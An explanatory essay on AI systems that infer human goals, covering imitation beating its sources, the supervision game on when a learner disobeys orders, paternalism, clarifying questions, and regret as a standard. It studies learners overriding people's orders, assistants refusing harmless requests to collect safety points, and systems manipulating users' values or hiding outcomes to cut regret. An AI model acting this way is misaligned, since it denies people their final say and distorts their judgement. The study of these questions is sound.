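Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally make a terrible one. Even at the lowest temperature, the network played Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23% at a temperature of 1. It improved much more by avoiding blunders than by finding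 brilliant moves, and the researchers say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player with random mistakes added. The stronger group's moves did vary less in common positions. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three networks. The two that improved both stopped at about 1500, so a network of that size may also be limited in how well it can play from a list of moves.

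The experiment also differs from simple voting because most chess games reach a position after about 15 moves that nobody in the data has faced before, so there are no votes to count. The network has to treat similar positions as the same, which the theorems do not cover.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. To test each one, they invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. Because the facts were invented, they could check every answer.

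*Skill denoising* is the voting effect from the chess experiment. When 100 simulated experts each got 20% of the facts right and were independently wrong about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. This works because experts who are right about a fact all give the same answer, while those who are wrong give different ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

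Voting fails when most people share the same misconception, but a model may still do well through *skill selection* if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% across both. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, plain imitation will be right (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 78% of the time in both fields, without lowering the temperature. The proof that imitation cannot beat the best source doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues show that, for two experts, plain imitation can beat both only if the one who knows more about a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. In their simulations, enough specialists could produce a nearly perfect model even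 when each knew only 1% of the facts.

*Skill generalisation* covers questions that no single source can answer. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model can combine the two facts to name the capital of the person's birth country. This was much harder, and the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from how often names and relations occur together. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact first. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts if this is simpler than memorising every combination, so training examples that combine many different pairs of facts should help.

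These experiments used artificial facts with definite answers, and the researchers note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills. The results also depend heavily on having many sources. A learner that has only one person's choices cannot use other people's choices to correct that person's habits, or turn to a better-informed source for a particular question. It may be able to combine things the person has shown separately, but it improves on the person mainly by removing their random error.

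### When the likeliest choice is wrong

Suppose someone wants only to get to work quickly, and takes route A on 60% of days and route B on the rest. A model that always takes route A could get there faster or slower than the driver, depending on why the driver switches routes.

| Why the driver takes route A on 60% of days | Driver takes the faster route | Model takes the faster route |
|---|---|---|
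| A is always faster, but the driver sometimes turns off by mistake | 60% | 100% |
| B is always faster, but a systematic error makes A look faster | 40% | 0% |
| The faster route varies, and the driver hears which it is on the radio | 100% | 60% |

If the slower route takes five minutes longer, the model saves an average of two minutes a day in the first case and loses two in each of the others. In the second case, the model makes every day a mistake that the driver makes only on most days. An exact imitation of the driver would still have taken route B on 40% of days. In the third case, the variation that looked like noise came from the driver using information that the model lacked, and C in the lens model equation measures this loss.

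Recording more days of the same data would not help, because all three drivers take route A on 60% of days. The learner could identify the third driver by adding the traffic news to its data and checking whether it explains when the driver changes route. Asking someone to make the same judgement twice under the same conditions can also show how much of their behaviour is random. But a systematic error would appear both times, so the repeat would not show whether the driver's usual route was the right one.

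The learner could time both routes to see which is faster. Goldberg could similarly check the clinicians and their models against the patients' diagnoses. There is no such check on whether a person really wants tea or coffee, so a learner that serves tea every morning is assuming that the person prefers the drink they choose most often.

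## Acting on inferred goals instead of instructions

When a person whose learner serves them tea every morning asks for coffee, they may want coffee that day, or they may be half asleep and have named the wrong drink, a mistake the learner could correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when a learner does better by disobeying, judged by the person's own reward function, which is a separate question from whether it has any right to disobey.

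### The supervision game

In each round of the game, the person orders the learner to do something, and the learner either obeys or does something else. Both want the person to score as highly as possible, but only the person knows the reward function. The learner has to infer it from the orders, and the person sometimes orders the wrong thing. In the simplest version, the learner's actions in one round don't affect the next.

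Milli and colleagues measure two things:

Obedience = the probability that the learner follows the order

Autonomy advantage = expected value of what the learner does − expected value of what the person ordered

A learner that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

Suppose the person orders coffee after three teas. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 point between the drinks, the probability that they prefer tea is 88%. Serving tea is better by 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points on average, so the learner serves tea despite the order. A second order for coffee would lower the probability to 73%, and the learner would serve tea again. After a third, the person would be equally likely to prefer either drink, and after a fourth, the learner would switch to coffee.

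### Why a correct model does at least as well as obedience

Milli and colleagues prove that a learner with a correct model does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The learner could always follow the latest order, and departs from it only when another option has a higher expected value given everything the person has ordered so far. The guarantee holds on average over all the reward functions the person might have, so the learner can still serve someone with unusual tastes badly.

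They also prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never makes a mistake, their latest order is the best option under every reward function that fits their orders, so the learner has no reason to change it. If they do make mistakes, the learner eventually knows their goals well enough to follow only the orders that are right. For the tea drinker with β = 1, that means obeying on 73% of mornings and gaining 0.27 points a morning on average.

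A more error-prone person has more to gain eventually, but their orders are worse evidence of what they want, so the learner takes longer to infer it. The table shows the autonomy advantage for three people who each prefer one drink by 1 point. The learner starts with no information about which drink that is, and serves whichever one the person has ordered more often, counting today's order.

| β | Share of orders that are mistakes | Advantage on the 3rd order | Advantage on the 11th order | Eventual advantage |
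|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

By the eleventh order, the learner has nearly reached the maximum for the most careful person but is less than halfway there for the most erratic one. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten options.

### The sore stomach

Now suppose the person ordered coffee because they have a sore stomach and the office's strong tea would make it worse. The learner's model doesn't account for sore stomachs, so the learner still puts the chance of a slip at 88% and serves tea.

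This could happen often. Say the person has a sore stomach one morning in five, and coffee is then better by 3 points. Because the difference is so large, they order coffee on 95% of those mornings. But tea is the more common order overall, so a learner that can't represent the sore stomach serves tea every day.

| Learner | Share of orders it follows | Average loss per morning |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 0.24 |
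| Can represent the sore stomach, after long experience | 78% | 0 |
| Cannot represent the sore stomach | 59% | 0.60 |

The learner with the missing feature disobeys far more than it should, and the person would be better off with a learner that did what they asked.

Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features of each option. A learner whose model included too few of them was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a learner that always obeyed. A learner whose model added irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

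The learner looks for goals that explain the person's orders. With too few features, it can't explain many good orders, so it dismisses them as mistakes. With too many, it can find a possible reason for almost any order. For example, if the learner also records the weather, an order for coffee on the first rainy day might mean that the person likes coffee when it rains. The learner will need several more rainy days to find out that the weather doesn't matter, and until then it assumes the order wasn't a mistake.

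Some omissions from the learner's model mean that a particular order can never be the single best choice. Suppose the learner assumes that each spoonful of sugar adds or subtracts the same amount of value, and the person can have none, one or two. If sugar is good, two is best, and if it is bad, none is best. One is as good as the other choices only if sugar makes no difference, so someone who always asks for one will look to the learner as if they don't care.

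Milli and colleagues use this kind of failure as a warning sign. They consider a learner that adopts whichever goals make the orders most probable, ignoring its initial beliefs about what people like. On the first order, such a learner is at least as obedient as any other that acts on inferred goals, because it follows any order that would be best under some reward function it can represent. So the learner can obey for the first ten rounds while checking whether each order, taken alone, meets that condition. If orders often fail the check, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

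The check would not detect the sore stomach, though, because with only two drinks, a preference for coffee fully explains any single order for coffee. Milli and colleagues conclude that learners should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The stomach example supports that advice, since the learner could not tell from its own calculations that it was making the person worse off.

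### Does a better choice justify overriding someone?

A theorem about expected value isn't enough to justify giving people something they didn't ask for, even if the learner has a perfect model. The argument for overriding their requests has three premises.

1. The learner's choice would serve the person's goals better, on average, than the person's order.
2. What serves a person's goals better is better for that person.
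3. It is permissible to do what is better for someone, even against their instructions, if it harms nobody else.

The theorem supports the first premise, but only for a learner with a correct model. The second premise is false for people who order tea so that a colleague can have the last of the coffee, because they have goals besides their own welfare. Critics of paternalism reject the third premise.

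The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do them good. If a learner serves tea to someone who ordered coffee, that seems very slightly paternalistic. The learner would have their consent if they had told it the night before to ignore whatever they asked for before nine o'clock.

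If the person hasn't consented, the learner's best defence is that it is serving their values and not its own. Philosophers distinguish *weak* paternalism, which interferes with how people pursue their ends, from *strong* paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. Forcing a seat belt on someone who values safety above convenience is weak paternalism, while forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in their hair is strong. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of their ideal self, and judgements that are mistaken only by someone else's.

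A learner that corrects people's slips is meant to help them achieve their own goals. But behaviour alone doesn't separate goals from mistakes, so the learner must rely partly on its designers' assumptions to decide what counts as a slip. When it gives tea to someone with a sore stomach, it works against their goals, even though its model predicts that the tea will serve them.

John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests a narrower version of the third premise. Someone who doesn't speak our language is about to step onto the bridge, so we can't warn them. A *soft* paternalist would stop them only to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them cross if they know and still want to. A *hard* paternalist might stop them even then. Soft paternalism would allow the learner to check that the person really means coffee, but would require it to accept the answer.

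Moral theories differ on whether anything stronger is acceptable. A consequentialist could allow an override that does more good than harm, although the harm might include the person's loss of control. Many Kantians would object that overriding a competent adult treats them as a mere means to their own good. Contractualists ask what interference we would all agree to if we knew enough about ourselves, including how easily we neglect the future. People might well agree to a learner that corrects slips they can easily reverse, but they seem less likely to accept one that has the final say.

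### Who has the last word

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why the final say matters even when very little depends on it. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. The refusal hardly threatens his deepest commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect his *sovereignty*, his right to the final say on what he eats. Even if he would have chosen differently under better conditions, that doesn't justify her refusal, because the decision was his and he has already made it.

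Enoch distinguishes sovereignty from *non-alienation*, which is being able to live by one's own deep commitments. What people would have wanted can matter a great deal for non-alienation. If an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, a doctor can reasonably consider what the patient would say if awake. If the patient would refuse for religious reasons, that counts against the transfusion, even if the doctor thinks the religion is wrong.

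A learner should probably treat its guesses differently once someone has given an order. Before a person arrives, a colleague can reasonably guess that they want tea and make it. If the person has already asked for coffee, that guess is a reason to check the order, but not to make tea instead.

Other considerations may outweigh sovereignty. Enoch discusses a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is deliberate. There might be good reasons to correct it anyway, perhaps including her own deeper commitments, but correcting it wouldn't respect her sovereignty. Likewise, a learner may be right to override someone to prevent a disaster, but it shouldn't describe this as doing what they asked.

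### Learning from mistakes and answering for them

Some people defend freedom of choice because they think each person knows their own situation best. AI could weaken that argument if it has more information than the person does. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome biases and missing information while leaving them free to choose. It also calls for legal safeguards, because such systems could manipulate people or serve someone else's interests.

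Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that choosing also develops judgement, as exercise develops a muscle. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may lose the ability to evaluate their options, even if they still have all of them. The essay cites an experiment in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on an exam they took without it. This is evidence that help can interfere with learning, but the essay offers no direct evidence that people who take advice about cars or insurance stop knowing what they want.

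The supervision game leaves this benefit out because the person's β never changes. Suppose a few unwanted coffees would make the tea drinker pay more attention, raising β from 1 to 2. They would then make mistakes on 12% of mornings instead of 27%, without any help. A learner that quietly corrected every mistake would remove this reason to pay attention. Learning from mistakes matters more for skills such as managing money than for ordering drinks, but it doesn't justify letting someone walk in front of a car.

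Overriding people also makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. A person who orders the wrong drink and gets it has made their own mistake, but if the learner gives them something else and they become ill, the blame might fall on its designers or on the office that installed it. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems gain more freedom to override people, and that a surprising override can damage trust even when it turns out well. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a flourishing life if a system is going to resist people's stated preferences to promote it.

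Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a machine must give reasons whenever it refuses an order. Users should be able to override a refusal made for their own safety if they take on the liability, but not one made to protect bystanders, because the bystanders haven't agreed to the risk. This division seems sensible, but the proposal would also let users override refusals made on ethical or legal grounds, such as a robot's refusal to send phishing emails. Making the sender liable would not protect the people who received the emails.

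### Asking, advising, delaying and overriding

A learner that doubts an order can do several things besides obeying or disobeying. Suppose a question costs the person 0.05 points of annoyance, replacing a drink costs 0.2, and the person says correctly which drink they want when the learner asks or serves the wrong one. After three teas and an order for coffee, the losses compared with serving the right drink straight away are:

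| Response | Expected loss according to the learner's model | Actual loss if the person has a sore stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee | 0.88 | 0 |
| Serve tea and refuse to replace it | 0.12 | 3 |
| Serve tea but replace it on request | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ask first | 0.05 | 0.05 |

According to the model, the best response is to serve tea and replace it if the person objects. Asking first is slightly more trouble, but it protects the person if the model is missing something, because they know about their stomach and the learner doesn't. Asking works less well if they are too sleepy to give a considered answer.

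*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth more than the trouble of asking. It uses a language model to predict how the person might answer and how much better it could do with each answer. In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

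In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the assistant after it acted. Their assistant relied on those corrections and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods needed more. They have not yet tested it with real users. In a study with real participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that people using an assistant trained to clarify requests answered fewer questions, wrote longer replies and got better results. It also argues that answering questions gives people more say in what the assistant produces.

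Guidelines differ on how readily an assistant should ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's rule, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), is that its models should usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. Exceptions include cases where the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, gives higher scores to models that ask when a request leaves out crucial information, because this generally supports people's agency.

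Most of this work concerns unclear requests, where the assistant has to guess. "Coffee, please" is clear, and the learner is uncertain only about whether the person means it. Acting first and accepting corrections later is reasonable when someone has left a detail open, but harder to defend when they have already decided, because they then have to ask twice.

A learner can offer advice and still follow the person's instruction. It could say "You usually have tea" while reaching for the coffee they asked for. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) recommends a similar role for chatbots, comparing them to professional advisers who must act in a client's interests. Such an adviser can advise on the health risks of vaping and leave the decision to the client. For advice to help, people also need to see what the learner has assumed about them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration*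 (2026) recommends keeping important interpretations of a person's goals visible and open to correction. Zhao and colleagues warn that AI systems often present subjective judgements in an authoritative tone, and suggest letting users edit the actions their system proposes.

Delaying makes sense when the person will soon be in a better state to decide and waiting does little harm. A learner could hold a large online purchase made at three in the morning until breakfast, then ask whether to go ahead. But if the item is in a sale that ends before breakfast, the delay overrides the person's decision.

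The case for overriding someone is strongest when they are in immediate danger and don't know it. A guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its blind handler tells it to go. The dog can see the car, and almost nobody wants to be run over, so it needs no special insight into the handler's goals. Slavkovik and colleagues say at one point that the user should not be able to overrule a robot guide dog in this situation, which conflicts with their rule about the user's own safety. Soft paternalism offers a way to reconcile the two by letting the robot refuse while there is no time to explain, then returning the decision to the handler once they understand the danger.

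Mirsky would sometimes go further. In one of her examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user might be careless, but they might also be quoting a contract that contains the error. Insisting on the correction repeats the sore-stomach mistake, and in a legal document it could be expensive. Her example of a guide robot is easier to accept. The robot foresees that the handler's route will lead to a dangerous crossing and suggests another route several streets earlier, which may avoid the need for an override.

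An assistant rewarded only for preventing harm can also refuse too readily. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model an assistant that can see hazards the person can't. It gains a point for blocking a harmful order, loses one for blocking a harmless order, and gets nothing when the person reaches their goal. If the person and the assistant reach a place with no safe way to the goal (a *safety trap*), the assistant can keep collecting points for ever while the person never reaches it. Hornig and Mirsky show that the person can avoid such traps by steering towards the goal, provided a safe route exists and the assistant always recognises harm correctly. Real assistants will sometimes misjudge harm, so people need some way to overrule them.

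## Whether later regret is the right standard

A learner that served tea to someone who ordered coffee could ask them that evening whether they wish it had brought coffee. People often judge their own decisions this way, and it would be easy to score a learner on the answers. Felt regret is therefore a candidate for measuring reflective preference, the standard in this section.

### Felt regret and reward shortfall

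Suppose a friend offers someone a bet with a 40% chance of winning £200 and a 60% chance of losing £50. On average it pays £80 − £30 = £50, so they should accept if they care only about the money and can afford to lose. Accepting has no reward shortfall, because the shortfall depends on expected value. But they will probably lose, and may then wish they had declined.

A bad choice can also go unnoticed. Someone who pays £15 a month more than they need to for electricity overpays by £1,800 over ten years, but they will never regret it if they never look at another tariff.

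Felt regret still has advantages as a test. A learner can calculate how far a choice fell short of the best one only after assuming which of the person's actions were mistakes. Asking the person "would you choose differently?" leaves more of that judgement to them. The learner must assume that the answer is honest and well informed, but it can actually get an answer, which it can't from an ideally informed version of the person.

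Regret also involves a comparison. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* defines regret as an emotion that arises when someone thinks about how much better things would be if they had decided differently. Satisfaction gives a learner less information, since someone can enjoy a late film and still wish they had gone to bed. People mostly regret things they could have controlled. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994), 77 people described 213 of their biggest regrets, and only 10 concerned events beyond their control.

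Later regret suggests a mistake only when the person wishes, overall, that they had acted differently, so the learner has to ask about that kind of regret. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) distinguishes this wish from the recognition that something about the choice was bad. Someone who leaves a good party to catch the last train may be sorry to miss the rest of the party without wishing they had stayed.

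### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known. Whether good and bad luck average out over many decisions depends on what the learner records. This table shows the average verdict on the £50 bet under four scoring methods.

| What the learner records | If the person accepts | If the person declines | Choice that looks better |
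|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regrets, result of a declined bet hidden | 60% | 0% | Decline |
| Number of regrets, result of a declined bet shown | 60% | 40% | Decline |
| Money missed, result of a declined bet hidden | £30 | £0 | Decline |
| Money missed, result of a declined bet shown | £30 | £80 | Accept |

Only the last method gives the right answer, and there the gap is exactly the £50 that the bet is worth. If X is the result of the bet, someone who accepts misses out on −X when X is negative, and someone who declines misses out on X when it is positive. The average amount missed by declining, minus the average amount missed by accepting, therefore always equals the average of X. So if regret were proportional to what people missed, and they always saw what the alternative would have brought, the choice with the lowest average regret would also be the choice with no shortfall.

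Real regret is not proportional to the shortfall. Gilovich and Medvec describe an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two investors. Mr. Paul considered selling his shares in company A to buy shares in company B, but kept them. Mr. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each would now be $1,200 richer if he had owned shares in company B, yet 92% of respondents thought Mr. George would feel more regret. If both men had the same information, their shortfall is the same, so the difference in expected regret comes from Mr. George having acted.

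*What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016) describes decision-justification theory, on which regret depends both on how badly the outcome compares with the alternative and on how justifiable the decision seems. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once it has happened, could therefore make regret worse. Someone who loses a bet with good odds and decides they "should have known" will find their decision harder to justify. A learner could reduce this problem by showing people what they knew when they chose.

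### A few days later or a lifetime later

Whether people regret a choice also depends on when the learner asks. In a telephone survey by Gilovich and Medvec, 45 of 60 adults said that, looking back on their lives, they regretted things they had not done more than things they had. People may simply have more missed opportunities to regret, so the researchers asked another 30 adults to compare their single biggest regret of each kind. Of these, 21 regretted the thing they had not done more.

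To reconcile this with results like the one about the two investors, Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret actions more at first and inactions more in the long run. One of their tests involved only 32 people. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated it with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Visitors compared their biggest regrets from either the last few days or their whole lives.

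| Share more troubled by something they did | Recent regrets | Lifetime regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
| Museum study, 2,600 people | 58% | 51% |

The change was in the same direction but shrank from 37 percentage points to 7, and museum visitors' lifetime regrets were almost evenly split. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were young and had less time to accumulate regrets about things they never did, but this is a guess because the comparison does not separate visitors by age. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that another replication, by Yeung and Feldman in 2022, supported the pattern in three of its four designs but with weaker effects. The pattern is probably real, but smaller than the original figures suggest.

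The likely causes of the pattern give little support to the idea that people judge better with time. Richardson and Gilovich explain that people do more to repair the results of their actions than of their failures to act, and work harder to come to terms with what they can't repair. Regret over an action can therefore fade even if the action was no wiser than it first seemed. People also romanticise what would have happened if they had acted, and the worries that stopped them come to seem less serious. Someone who turned down a job abroad at 25 may at 60 imagine only the good parts of the life they missed.

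Even the importance of these long-term regrets is debatable. Daniel Kahneman argued that they are mostly wistful and not very troubling. He studied the question with the original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec, in *Varieties of regret*, and they found that regretted actions mainly provoke "hot" emotions such as anger. A learner would have some reason to advise against the job abroad if it were scored on next week's regrets, and some reason to recommend it if it were scored on the regrets of old age, but neither score would show which advice is better.

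### Whether expected approval is a reason to act

Harman's main argument is that expecting to be glad of a choice is not always a good reason to make it. The reasoning seems sensible when someone decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because they will be glad tomorrow that they did. But it also implies that a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child should have one now, since she will love the child and be glad she had them, and few people would accept that.

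An obvious explanation is that she will be glad either way, since if she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then. Harman replies that when we expect to be happy with either choice, we usually conclude that both are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen still isn't. She also can't just choose whatever would make her gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who is just about coping with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. Mary would be only mildly pleased with her prudence if she didn't have the child, but if she did, she would find the thought of life without that child unbearable.

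Harman blames a principle called Reflection for Desires. Roughly, it requires people to prefer something now if they can expect to prefer it later, provided that the later preference will be reasonable and they will be no worse at judging than they are now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But preferences can reasonably change when attachments do. The mother's later gladness is reasonable because she loves her child, but at fourteen she doesn't yet have a child to love.

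Harman applies the same reasoning to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. The parents can reasonably be glad of who their child is, but that doesn't show they should have refused the implant. Harman also makes the controversial claim that the child would have been better off hearing, but the argument against the principle does not depend on it.

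Later approval can still be evidence that a choice was good. A person who works on a paper, for example, will be glad they did because it made things go better. But their gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from an attachment that the choice created or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

A more demanding test would be to do something only if we would be glad we did it and would regret not doing it. The fourteen-year-old's choice does not pass, since she would be glad either way. Harman leaves open whether this test ever fails. To apply it, a learner would need to predict how the person would judge each option, but many records contain a judgment only of the option the person took.

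### Later values and present ones

Harman also describes someone who does not mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. If they joined the army reserves, they would become tougher and more obedient, and they would be glad of it because their values would have changed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how much weight such later values should have.

Parfit takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gave his future desires the same weight as his present ones, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks this would be irrational, because the young man would be giving what he now thinks worthless the same weight as what he thinks justified. In Parfit's view, when a choice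 depends on values or ideals, the young man should give priority to the ones he holds now.

A person has reason to defer to their later values if they expect to become wiser. But as Parfit points out, someone who believes that their later view will be better justified has in effect already adopted it. If they expect their judgement to get worse, they should give more weight to their earlier views. So before a learner defers to a person's later regret, it needs some reason besides the regret itself to think that the change in values was an improvement.

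Parfit also describes losing a desire without changing his values. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to become one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he never came to think poetry mattered less. It is hard to believe he still had a strong reason to write poems after that. If desires lose their force once they are past, Parfit asks, why must desires that someone does not yet have count as much now as present ones?

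This does not mean people can ignore the future. Parfit holds that on every plausible theory of self-interest, later pain matters as much as present pain to how well someone's life goes. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that future reasons sometimes do have authority over present decisions. A learner could therefore warn the young man that a tattoo will be painful to remove. The prediction that he will grow more conventional is a weaker reason to tell him not to get one.

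### Lowering regret without serving the person

In the cases so far, the person's later view changed by itself or because of their choice. A learner that talks to someone every day can also change that view directly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her satisfaction is real, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

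Carroll and colleagues represent this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but he rates it at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system does this for three days, and leaving him alone would score 0.

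| Whose judgement counts | Total over three days |
|---|---|
| Bob before the first day | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is when each day begins | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob after the last day | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A test based on later regret would score the system by Bob's final view, which gives the system the strongest incentive to change him. Changing him even for a single day would improve its score. Carroll and colleagues call this a carte blanche for influence.

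Using only the person's initial view is not safe either. In a story that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. It could also stop people from outgrowing bad ideas. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all of them either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One permits a policy only if every version of the person that could result would rate it at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

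A learner can lower people's regret without changing their values, by hiding how the alternatives turned out. If it never reveals the result of a declined bet, it can advise against every good bet and receive no complaints. A shopping assistant could do the same by not mentioning that the price fell the day after a purchase.

It could also exploit the biases in how people look back. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, by Gorman and Armstrong (2022), illustrates the general danger with a simulated video service. A user's chance of finishing a video is exp(−d² − e²), where d is the distance between the video and what they like, and e is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on them. Only d affects how much they benefit:

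Value to the user = 10 − 100d²

A score of zero means a video is worth as much to the user as whatever else they could be doing. A video with d² = 0.07 and e² = 0.68 is worth 3 points, but the user finishes it only 47% of the time. They finish a video with d² = 0.12 and e² = 0.13 78% of the time, and lose 2 points. In the simulations, when a system had complete information about its users and maximised completed videos, users finished about 77% of them and lost an average of 2.4 points. When a system chose the videos they would most enjoy, they finished about 46% and gained an average of 3 points.

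Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. But in their model, every system that maximised completed videos left users worse off, including one that at first knew only their preferences, so much of the harm came from the target. A learner that aimed to minimise regret could do similar harm. If decision-justification theory is right, it could reduce regret by giving people a convincing excuse for a choice instead of a better option, and a more accurate model of their regret would make this easier.

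### Regret in conversations with an AI assistant

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues reported evidence from real users. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. To protect privacy, they worked from automatically generated summaries of groups of conversations.

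Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

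Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. In another group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or became isolated. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A learner scored on regret would therefore have learned more from someone who regretted an awkward text message than from someone who lost friends over a delusion but expressed no regret.

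Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, and less often than average when they had acted against their values.

These findings don't show how often people regret following an AI system's advice. Sharma and colleagues used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, so they would have missed many people who did so and felt fine. They also saw only single conversations, and someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. They consider their rates a likely lower bound, although their classifiers also make mistakes. They had no comparison group of people who wrote their own messages, and such people surely sometimes regret what they send too. Many of the regretted messages led to rejection or arguments. If the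 replies had been warm, fewer people might have complained that the words weren't theirs.

### When regret is usable evidence

Regret over a choice is reasonable evidence that it went against someone's reflective preference if several conditions hold:

- The person knows what their choice led to and has a fair idea of what the alternative would have brought.
- They judge the choice by what they could have known, or the learner has enough similar cases to average out luck and measures how much each person missed.
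- The verdict does not depend on an attachment or a set of values that the choice itself created, unless the person would have accepted that change beforehand.
- The learner has not shaped the verdict by persuading the person or by controlling what they find out.
- The verdict is much the same whether the learner asks after a week or a year. If it isn't, there must be a reason to trust one of those moments more.

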